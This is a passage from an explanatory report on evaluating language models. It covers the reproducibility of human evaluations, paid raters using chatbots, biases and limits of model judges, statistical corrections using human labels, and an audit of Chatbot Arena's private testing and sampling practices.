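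Other repeats differed more from the original results. In one experiment, three raters ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. One laboratory that repeated it found the same order as the original for all three pairs of systems, but another did so for only one pair. In an experiment on meeting summaries, raters gave the reference summaries an average of 4.70 out of 5 in the original, 4.60 in one repeat and 2.40 in the other. Because the recorded design was the same, Belz and Thomson suggest that the choice of raters or the quality of the repeat explains such differences.

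Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight further repeats of six experiments.

| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | CV* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four summaries was most and least informative | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to a sentence | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
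| Readability of questions and answers for children's stories | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluation, although one of the five compared only two systems and so had a 50% chance of matching by luck. The worst result was for factual errors, on which people might be expected to agree. The original two raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions, while the new pair found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. The raters could search the internet, but checking a scientific definition takes effort and some knowledge, and with only two raters, one careless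 or very strict person can change the ranking.

For the first time, the organisers also used model judges to investigate disagreements. They gave the raters' instructions to as many language models as the original had human raters per item. The models ranked the three systems for scientific definitions in the same order as the original. When choosing between two summaries, their choices matched the original and the repeat that had confirmed it. The check was inconclusive for the rewritten sentences, because the models matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the repeat on 9.

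Belz and colleagues think that a human result is more likely to be right if other raters and the models all support it, but add that the repeat that disagreed may have had unusual raters. This check is most convincing for the definitions, since a definition is either correct or not. It is weaker for the summaries, because with only two systems to compare, the models' ratings had to match one human result or the other, and if the models all tend to rate a certain style higher, their agreement is not independent evidence.

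Across the 2023 to 2025 rounds, eight of the 26 sets of results had a good CV*, 13 had a medium one and five had a poor one. Thirteen of the 14 sets with at least seven raters had a CV* below 23. The two worst results came from tasks in which raters counted things, such as repetitions.

Human evaluations may be more reproducible when raters compare systems than when they score each one separately. The average CV* was 16.35 for comparisons and 23.06 for separate scores. However, these averages come from 11 and 10 experiments respectively, and the difference between them is smaller than its standard error. The comparison also favours relative judgements, because strict raters cannot lower every system's score at once when one system's win is another's loss.

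The organisers described the 2025 round as probably the last, and there appears to have been no 2026 round.

### What better reporting would and would not fix

Better reporting would fix much of what stopped ReproHum at the start. If the original researchers had published their instructions and files, other people could have repeated more experiments and spotted some of the errors, such as the mismatched totals and unequal workloads.

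Reporting was still poor in the chatbot era. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer computer-generated texts. They checked for 20 reporting details, of which they expected 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. The median paper reported seven, even though any mention counted, however vague. About half the papers included the guidelines for raters, and none used a power analysis to choose the number of judgements.

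A rough comparison with the earlier survey suggests some progress in reporting the number of raters, which was unclear in 51% of ReproHum's 116 papers and missing from 23% of the newer ones. The number of judgements was unclear in 13% of the older papers, and 15% of the newer ones omitted the sample size. Attitudes may be changing faster than practice. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025), Thomson, Reiter and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, and found that their views and experience were moving towards better practice.

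Complete reporting would not make different raters agree. The ReproHum laboratories that reached opposite conclusions about the fact-checking explanations worked from the same information. The only ways to reduce this kind of variation are to use more raters or to choose raters who represent the people whose preferences matter.

Vague criteria are a related problem. In the readability experiment, the instruction to raters mentioned readability, grammar and clear language but asked for a single score. Two teams repeated the experiment, although they may not have followed the same procedure. One team's scores were close to the original, with a CV* of 4.79, and the other's were much lower, with a CV* of 25.85. Other teams can copy a published instruction, but their raters still have to interpret it.

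Developers also withdraw old model versions. If the evaluator saved the answers, new raters can still judge the same texts. In many chatbot studies, however, raters write their own prompts or hold a conversation, so each reply depends on what the rater has just typed. Nobody can repeat such a study in full once the model is gone, however well it was documented.

### Raters who use chatbots

Paid raters can now ask a chatbot to do their work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often this happened in July and August 2025. They paid 250 people in the United States $15 an hour to complete a survey about drones, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another supplier of paid participants, of using a chatbot. Each figure comes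 from about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, but the difference between the sites is far too large to be chance.

This matters for repeat experiments because, among the ReproHum papers that reported who the raters were, 60% had used crowdsourcing, nearly always on Mechanical Turk. A researcher who recruits there today could follow the published method exactly and still get judgements from a very different source.

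Countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, compared with four among the 50 people they hadn't asked. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to lower-quality data.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from chatbots. They mostly judged by writing style and suspiciously fast completion, neither of which is proof. Researchers who had seen such answers may also have been more likely to take part in the survey. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

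Both studies concern written answers, so their percentages do not apply directly to preference judgements. Choosing between two answers takes only a click, which gives raters less reason to use a chatbot but also leaves less evidence if they do. A rater could ask a chatbot which answer is better, and the evaluator would then be paying human rates for a model's judgement. Repeating the evaluation might not expose this, because if raters in both runs consulted the same chatbot, the results could agree unusually well and still be weak evidence of what people prefer.

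### Comparing the remedies

The ReproHum team recommends the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form on which researchers record who the raters were, what they saw and how they answered. It preserves information that might be lost when a student leaves. But Belz and colleagues warn that researchers can answer every question and still be too vague for anyone to repeat the work. They suggest asking an outsider to complete the form and seeing where that person gets stuck. A datasheet also records what researchers believe they did, so if their software failed to randomise the items without their knowledge, they would still report that the order was random.

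Publishing the actual files is therefore more useful, where confidentiality allows it. With the texts, the raters' interface, the software and the anonymised judgements, other researchers can check the calculations and rerun the experiment without writing to anyone. Sharing the files takes little work if the original researchers save everything during the experiment, and much more if they have to reconstruct it years later.

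Automation could prevent some mistakes. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, argue that software should handle as much of an experiment as is practical, because many errors come from doing steps by hand. The software also needs testing. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, cite research on bugs that persist even when a result reproduces.

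Standard criteria would help with vague instructions. If many studies used the same definition of fluency and the same question, researchers could measure the method's reproducibility once, and later studies could rely on the result. But a standard question may not be the one a builder-consumer needs answered. The company that drafts insurance letters cares whether a letter states the policy correctly, and it could not learn this from raters' answers to a question about fluency, however well tested. A sensible compromise is to include a standard question for comparison and add specific questions that have been tested on two separate groups of raters.

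These measures all take time, and authors have little reason to adopt them if journals accept papers without them. Reiter suggests first changing how journals review papers. The minimum report can be short, since Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their own study into one paragraph.

### How far the findings apply to chatbots

None of the 26 experiments compared modern chatbots, and some of the findings apply to chatbots better than others. The findings about missing details and mistakes probably apply, because they concern how researchers work, whatever system they test. Ratings of chatbots should also vary between groups of raters, and may vary more, because an open-ended conversation gives people more to disagree about than a simplified sentence.

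In other ways, chatbot preference studies resemble the experiments that reproduced well. They ask for relative judgements with only a few possible answers, and the large ones use many more raters than a typical NLP experiment. All seven ReproNLP experiments with a similar design had a CV* below 22.

The rankings that held up in repeat experiments often involved large differences between systems. In the 2025 paraphrase experiment, the best system won about 79% of its comparisons, and the next best about 47%. By contrast, the leader in Arena's November snapshot is expected to win only 51% of the points against the second-placed model, so even a perfectly run repeat of ordinary size would often reverse their order. Detecting that gap reliably would take 26,300 decisive judgements. At $1.25 each, they would cost about $33,000, more than 16 times ReproHum's limit for a single study.

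## Comparisons with cheaper measures: automatic benchmarks and model judges

Evaluators who cannot afford thousands of human judgements can use automatic benchmarks or replace the human raters with model judges. Either is a good substitute only if it leads to the same choice of model as human judgements would.

### Benchmarks as predictors of human ratings

Schaeffer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested benchmarks on the company's four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. At least three raters compared each answer with one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings into 55 scores per model, one for each kind of request, and compared these with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks.

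Most benchmark scores correlated positively with the human ratings. But models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings in three categories: safety, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and prompts designed to provoke dishonest answers. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering correlated only weakly with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe answers, or that safety benchmarks may be poor.

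Results from four models of one family cannot establish much about how well an automatic measure predicts human preference. Meta trained the four on the same amount of text and fine-tuned them by the same methods, so they differ mainly in size, and most abilities improve with size. Among four children aged 4, 7, 10 and 13, shoe size would predict reading scores almost perfectly, but it would not show which of two ten-year-olds reads better. Builder-consumers face a similar problem, because they usually choose between models of similar strength from different developers.

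With only four models, a benchmark can also correlate strongly with human ratings by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a benchmark unrelated to human ratings would match the human ranking one time in 24. Among 160 such benchmarks, about seven would match it.

The researchers also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations in the table, and they interpreted the main one as general ability. But four models can never produce more than three dimensions, because once each score is expressed as a difference from the average, any three differences determine the fourth.

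Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict the human ratings of the fourth from its benchmark scores. The predictions were close, but the formula had about 150 inputs and was fitted to only three data points, and they warn against reading too much into the result. A harder test would be to predict the ratings of another developer's models.

### How a model judge works, and its biases

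Model judges can assess open-ended answers that no answer key covers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score one answer. Scoring takes fewer steps when there are many models, but it can miss small differences, and scores tend to shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

In a typical comparison, software sends the judge model a prompt, two unnamed answers and instructions. The judge writes a short justification and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The software then sends the same answers in the opposite order. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise, the software records a tie.

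The judge gets a second request because the order of the answers can affect its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, picked one of them about 69% of the time. Qwen's verdicts hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test. A model judge's results can therefore be highly reproducible because it repeats the same mistake.

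Judges may also favour long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between answer length and verdicts in any of the 21 models. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested a different group of models on answers altered to bring out particular biases, and reports length-bias rates of 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. A judge that shows little length bias on ordinary answers may therefore still favour answers that a developer has padded.

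Correcting for length can make a model judge less accurate if people have good reason to prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a collection of summaries in which people scored the longer ones much higher. After a correction for length, the judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

Model judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight unlabelled answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. The study compared the models' rankings with each other and not with doctors' rankings, so it shows favouritism but not which rankings were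 right.

Better instructions reduce some biases in model judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a judge checked its first verdict for a named bias and then decided again. This raised the accuracy of one of Google's Gemma 4 models from 76% to 92% on a test of bias towards long answers. But the evaluator must know which bias to name.

### Why rankings can agree when single judgements do not

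The best-known evidence for model judges came from Arena-Hard, a 500-prompt test that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) presented in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Several of these researchers had also built Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, seeing each pair in both orders, at a cost of about $20 per model. At $1.25 per judgement, human judges would have cost $625 for the same 500 comparisons.

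Li and colleagues reported 98.6% agreement with Arena's ranking of 20 models on difficult English prompts, after statistically removing the effects of length and formatting from both rankings. Agreement with Arena's ordinary English ranking was 90.9%.

The agreement figure also seems to leave out close pairs. Under the published definition, a pair of models scores zero if either ranking cannot separate them with confidence, and the scores are averaged over all pairs. Arena-Hard separated only 86.8% of the pairs, so agreement could not have been higher than that. The rank correlation, which includes every model, was also 98.6%, but the models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so many pairs must have been easy to order.

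A judge can reproduce a ranking while getting many individual comparisons wrong. Suppose a judge contradicts people on 30% of comparisons, at random:

| Pair | People prefer the first model | Judge prefers the first model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 58% |
| B and C | 60% | 54% |
| A and C | 78% | 61% |

In the first row, the judge picks A in 49 of the 70 comparisons that A won and in nine of the 30 that B won, for a total of 58. The random errors move every result closer to one half but don't change the order.

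Now suppose the judge still disagrees with people on 30 of the 100 comparisons between A and B, but only on ones where people preferred A, because the judge favors B's longer answers. A then wins 40 comparisons instead of 70, and the ranking reverses. The agreement rate is 70% in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from that rate alone whether to trust the ranking.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found the same thing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A simulated judge that was right 60% of the time and made random errors otherwise ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B, as a judge, was right 79% of the time, but its errors were not random, and it got the order of the ten best models badly wrong.

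### Tests of model judges against people

JUDGE-BENCH is the broadest comparison of model judges with human judgements. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) collected its 20 datasets and tested 11 models from that period. The datasets contain labels and scores, not choices between two answers. Much of the analysis uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

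GPT-4o's agreement with human judgements, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on a set of ordinary instruction-following tasks but averaged only 0.28 across the datasets with labels. On one collection of safety judgements it was −0.24, which is worse than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found benchmarks misleading on safety, so evaluators have particular reason to keep using people for safety questions. On datasets with scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. A model judge that agrees well with ordinary raters may therefore be a poor substitute for an expert, such as an experienced insurance clerk.

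Model judges are also weak at close comparisons. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 models with 12 judges. The best combinations of judge and prompts matched Arena's ranking with a correlation above 0.9. But when the researchers kept only pairs whose Arena ratings differed by up to about 40 points, agreement fell by 25 points in one typical set-up, even though they had already removed pairs that Arena's voters could not separate. The ratings of Arena's ten leading models span a smaller range than those 40 points.

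Gao and colleagues also found that the judges with the most accurate individual verdicts did not always produce the best rankings. For a fixed budget, they recommend using more prompts rather than more comparisons on each prompt.

Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers but barely better at predicting what people like. Norman and colleagues compared judges released between 2024 and 2026. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, it rose only from 0.45 to 0.49. The gain on MT-Bench was small partly because people disagree with one another, so no judge can match them all.

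Norman and colleagues warn that developers often quote raw agreement, and that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. If wins were evenly split between the two answers, correcting for chance would reduce 85% agreement only to a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

In the most direct recent test, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models judged 4,000 battles that Arena visitors had already voted on. The battles involved nine models, which form 36 pairs. Of these, 33 met often enough to analyse, and voters had a clear favourite in 23.

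| Judge | Pairs ranked in voters' order, of 36 | Clear favourites: right | Wrong | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Before the study, Han and Kim predicted that rankings would stay close to the voters' ranking whichever judge they used, but the results did not support this. The two cheap models at the top of the table matched the voters' ranking more closely than Anthropic's larger models did, so an evaluator cannot find the judge closest to users by buying the most capable model. This closer match does not make the cheap models more accurate, since a voter may like the worse answer.

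A model judge that closely matches human voters can need fewer verdicts than human voting does. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to identify the voters' favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Luna could not identify the favourite reliably in 16 pairs, even with all its available verdicts.

Evaluators without human votes often check one model judge against another. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so the second judge added nothing. Luna and Haiku agreed on a clear result in only eight of the 23 pairs and were right in seven of those. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena of 1,460 battles with twelve judges. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

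The study covers only nine models, and the researchers dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. Each battle has only one vote, so the data cannot show whether a disagreement was the judge's mistake or one visitor's unusual taste. Despite these limits, the human votes were necessary to tell Haiku from Luna.

### Correcting many machine judgements with a few human ones

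An evaluator who needs some human judgements anyway can also use them to correct the model judge. Suppose the insurance company has a model judge compare 10,000 pairs of letters, and the judge picks the new model's letter in 62% of them. People then judge another 200 pairs and pick the new model's letter in 55%, while the judge picks it in 60% of the same 200. The judge's rate was five points too high on the sample, so the company subtracts five points from 62% and estimates that people would prefer the new model's letter 57% of the time.

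In general,

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (people's average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

Prediction-powered inference uses a sample of human judgements to estimate and correct a model judge's average bias. The correction works whatever the cause of the bias, but the estimate is itself uncertain. Dorner and colleagues calculated how many human judgements the method can save when it gives the judge's verdicts the best possible weight. If machine verdicts are free and their correlation with people's verdicts is ρ, the evaluator still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original human judgements. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 75%.

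They then proved that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each verdict has two possible values, such as right or wrong.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

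To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge marks 900 of those answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 errors are correct answers that it marks as wrong. The 800 answers it passes are then all correct, and people do not need to check them. Half of the 200 it rejects are wrong, so its verdict on those is no more informative than a coin toss.

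Without the judge, the variance per answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, it is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, because only a fifth of the answers remain uncertain. People must therefore label 56% as many answers as before. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, this share falls towards one half but never reaches it, because the judge always makes as many errors as the model.

The theorem's last assumption suits exam questions better than preference comparisons, because a model that wins 51% of its comparisons counts as succeeding 51% of the time, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula for the savings still applies. The table below uses it for two nearly equal models and a judge that errs equally in both directions, starting from the 731 decisive judgements needed to detect a margin of 0.06.

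| Judge agrees with people | Human judgements still needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 702 |
| 70% | 614 |
| 80% | 468 |
| 85% | 373 |
| 90% | 263 |

For such close comparisons, a judge must agree with people about 85% of the time to halve the number of human judgements needed. Flash-Lite had the highest kappa in Han and Kim's study, 0.30, which corresponds to roughly 70% agreement when neither the judge nor the person calls a tie. It would save only about one human judgement in six. Dorner and colleagues found that using GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench could save less than half of the human judgements for every model.

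Flash-Lite found the voters' favourites with very few verdicts, but it would save little here because the correction is for evaluators who do not know whether a judge agrees with the voters and must use human judgements to find out. An evaluator who already knows that the judge agrees can rely on its verdicts alone.

A judge can save more labels than the theorem's limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the saving can reach three quarters. Dorner and colleagues also tested each MMLU subject separately, in case the judge was stronger in some. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, it could save more than half the labels in only six of 57 subjects.

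Later research mostly tries to use human labels better or to improve the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures how often a judge classifies good and bad answers correctly and uses both rates to correct the final score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds similar error rates into the estimate and allows them to vary between types of answer. Dorner and colleagues' method does not use this information, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the evaluator knows the judge's error rates.

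*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses a judge's internal signals as well as its verdicts. With the same 256 human labels, this method predicted people's preferences better than instructing the judge to ignore length and order. It requires access to the model's internals, which commercial developers rarely give. The paper does not claim that the resulting labels are equal to human ones. None of this work refutes the theorem, and the original formula already implies that a judge people agree with more often would save more labels.

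### Whose preferences a substitute reproduces

Evaluators usually choose a model judge because its ranking matches an existing one, so the judge's results depend on that ranking's voters and prompts. Arena-Hard relies on Arena for both. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from the site, removed non-English prompts and those from longer conversations, and kept the ones that GPT-4 Turbo rated as specific, complex or technically demanding. They acknowledge that this may favour technical subjects. They then measured success by agreement with Arena's voters, so reproducing any distortion in Arena's ranking would count as success. Reweighting benchmarks to match human preferences has the same limitation.

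The insurance company could therefore adopt a judge with 98.6% agreement without knowing whether its customers would like the letters. To learn more, it could ask policyholders to compare 200 pairs of letters and experienced staff to check the same letters for errors. If the judge agreed with policyholders on 70% of the pairs, the true rate would probably lie between 64% and 76%. The company could use those 200 judgements to correct the judge's verdicts on thousands of other letters.

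## Audits of a public voting site: Chatbot Arena

Some evaluators choose model judges that match Chatbot Arena's ranking, so any distortion in the ranking carries over to those judges. Singh, Nan and colleagues audited the ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using records of about 2 million battles that covered 243 models from 42 developers. They concluded that Arena's rules had given a few large developers an unfair advantage. Arena replied that several of their claims were wrong.

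Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals. Arena was defending the ranking its reputation depends on.

### Counting the private tests

Arena leaves its private tests of unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them on the site itself. Between January and March 2025, their software collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked both models in each battle to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so this did not affect the scores.

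Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta's 27 all appeared in one month, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. A smaller sample from Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images added 16 more, bringing Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private models from university laboratories.

A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence of its origin. Answers from several of Arena's experimental models identified them as ChatGPT, and the researchers attributed these models to Arena only because they recognised the codenames. Meta also lets other companies download and modify Llama, so an answer identifying a model as Llama does not establish that Meta made it. Another 14 private models gave no answer that identified their maker. The count is therefore approximate, but Arena did not challenge it in its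 reply, arguing instead that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. Each copy meets different voters and prompts, so the measured scores differ by chance:

1,391, 1,394, 1,396, 1,398, 1,399, 1,401, 1,402, 1,404, 1,406, 1,409

The scores average 1,400, but the developer releases the last copy and advertises 1,409. A rival who submits an equally good model once can expect only 1,400.

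Singh and colleagues calculated that chance typically moves a score by about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. Picking the best score among several copies of a model raises it, on average, by about 0.56 times this amount for two copies, 1.54 times for ten and 2.25 times for 50. With 3,000 votes per copy, the best of ten should therefore score about 10 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14.

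The researchers put the gain from luck alone at about 18 points for 50 identical copies, but they used an approximation that overstates the gain for numbers this small. Arena put it at about 11 points. Ties may explain much of the remaining difference, since they make scores vary less. If 30% of votes were ties, the 14-point gain would fall to about 12, close to Arena's figure.

Arena called an 11-point gain minimal, but the top ten models were only 26 points apart in November 2026, so a gain of that size could easily move a model up several places.

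Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes arrive, which is correct if the developer releases the same model and voting continues. In the example, the lucky copy's score of 1,409 came from 3,000 votes. After another 3,000, its combined score should be about 1,404.5, and after 27,000 more it should be within a point of 1,400. But the developer may already have announced the higher score by then.

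### When the variants differ

Developers usually test versions that differ in their training rather than identical copies, and some really are better than others. Singh and colleagues simulated this case by drawing variants from a range of strengths around an average score of 1,200.

The audit reports inconsistent results for the simulation. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but the detailed account and the appendix give about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the spread determined the result. The objection is sound, because gaining 100 points by picking the best of ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores, while gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27. The simulation shows that testing many variants can help a developer,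 but it does not measure how much any developer gained.

It also matters how much of the gain is real. If 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes, the best measured score should be about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect the winning variant's greater strength, and only about four are luck. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as bias, whereas Arena says any substantial gain must come from a better model.

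Arena is right that the winning variant would usually keep most of its lead in new votes, but that lead measures only how much Arena's visitors prefer it. A developer that tests 27 variants can find the one these visitors like most, instead of having to guess like a developer that tests only one. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and showed that the weaker family could finish ahead if only its developer was allowed to choose among variants. How much that choice helps other users depends on how closely their preferences match those of Arena's visitors.

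### The test on the live site

In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena they were the same. They also submitted different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, all serious candidates for release.

| Models tested | Lower score | Higher score | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies, 8B | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
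| Two different versions, 32B | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, as they should. If those margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the result isn't evidence of a fault in the scoring. But four other models ranked between the copies, which shows that models can be five places apart without differing in quality. Arena also complained that the audit had left out the margins of error, which the current version includes.

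The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that size would appear only about 3% of the time. This supports the idea that testing several candidates can find one that voters prefer, but a single pair from one developer cannot show how large the gain usually is.

### Was the policy secret, and was it fair?

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an "unstated policy" open only to preferred developers. Arena replied that it had published its rules on 1 March 2024. LMSYS (2024) did make private testing and withdrawal public by setting out the main steps: add the model under an anonymous label, collect votes until the score settles or the developer withdraws the model, and share the results privately.

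The permission to test several variants at once was less clear. Arena promised in its reply to state the permission explicitly, and LMArena later added a sentence to its *Chatbot Arena Policy* saying that all developers may run such tests if the system has room. A developer who read only the earlier steps could reasonably have assumed it was allowed one test per model.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. According to The Decoder, it said it tried to meet every request for testing within its capacity. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had run no private tests before this study, and it submitted at least some of those models to measure the effect of private testing. The figure shows that a smaller company could get access once it asked, but not that smaller companies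 had known they could ask.

Arena's first response stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, because a company can still submit dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score. The policy also hides useful information, since readers can't tell whether a developer succeeded at its first attempt or its twenty-seventh.

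### Which models voters see

The audit also found that some models appeared in far more battles than others. On their peak days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers collected, while the highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

These maximums have the same weakness as the scores the audit criticises, because the highest of many noisy daily figures is usually too high. Google's maximum comes from 52 of 152 battles on one day, and OpenAI's from 34 of 100. But the gap between 34% and 3.3% is much too large to be due to chance.

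Arena did not dispute that it shows some models more often. It said that it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best. Singh and colleagues wanted it to use a rule Arena's researchers had proposed in 2024, which gives more battles to the pairs whose results are most uncertain. That rule would produce a more precise ranking from the same number of votes, but visitors would see more answers from weaker models.

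Arena's software listed 47 models as retired, but the auditors found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing, with an average of ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They called these models "silently deprecated". Removal affected about 88% of models whose developers publish the trained weights, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The lack of notice is a fair complaint, but the rates differ only modestly between the groups.

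Removing a model can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking if the prompts later change. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type of task but only 20% on the second. When the researchers removed D before the second type became common, its score reflected only its poor early results. The scores of the other three models changed too, because the formula uses results against D to estimate their strength. Arena's prompts do change over time. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

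A second simulation restricted which of seven models could be compared with each other. When few comparisons linked the models, the fitted ranking put four of the seven in the wrong place. If no comparison connects two groups of models, the formula cannot place both groups on one scale.

Singh and colleagues designed both examples to show what could go wrong, and neither measures the error in Arena's published ranking. The problem is probably greatest for old models. Arena can compare two current leaders well without the old models if it often pairs the leaders with each other and with the same opponents.

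### Who receives the prompts

Developers also learn from each battle what Arena's visitors ask. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt sent to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data involving it. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. In the researchers' own tests, Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

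The audit estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data, OpenAI 20.4%, and fully open-source models 8.8%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the audit separately counts models whose weights are public but whose licences carry restrictions. It estimated that these had received another 29.7%, which brings the total for the two groups to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

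The prompts are useful to developers partly because some of them reappear in the next month's test. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models, on average about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To estimate the value of this data, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

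| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
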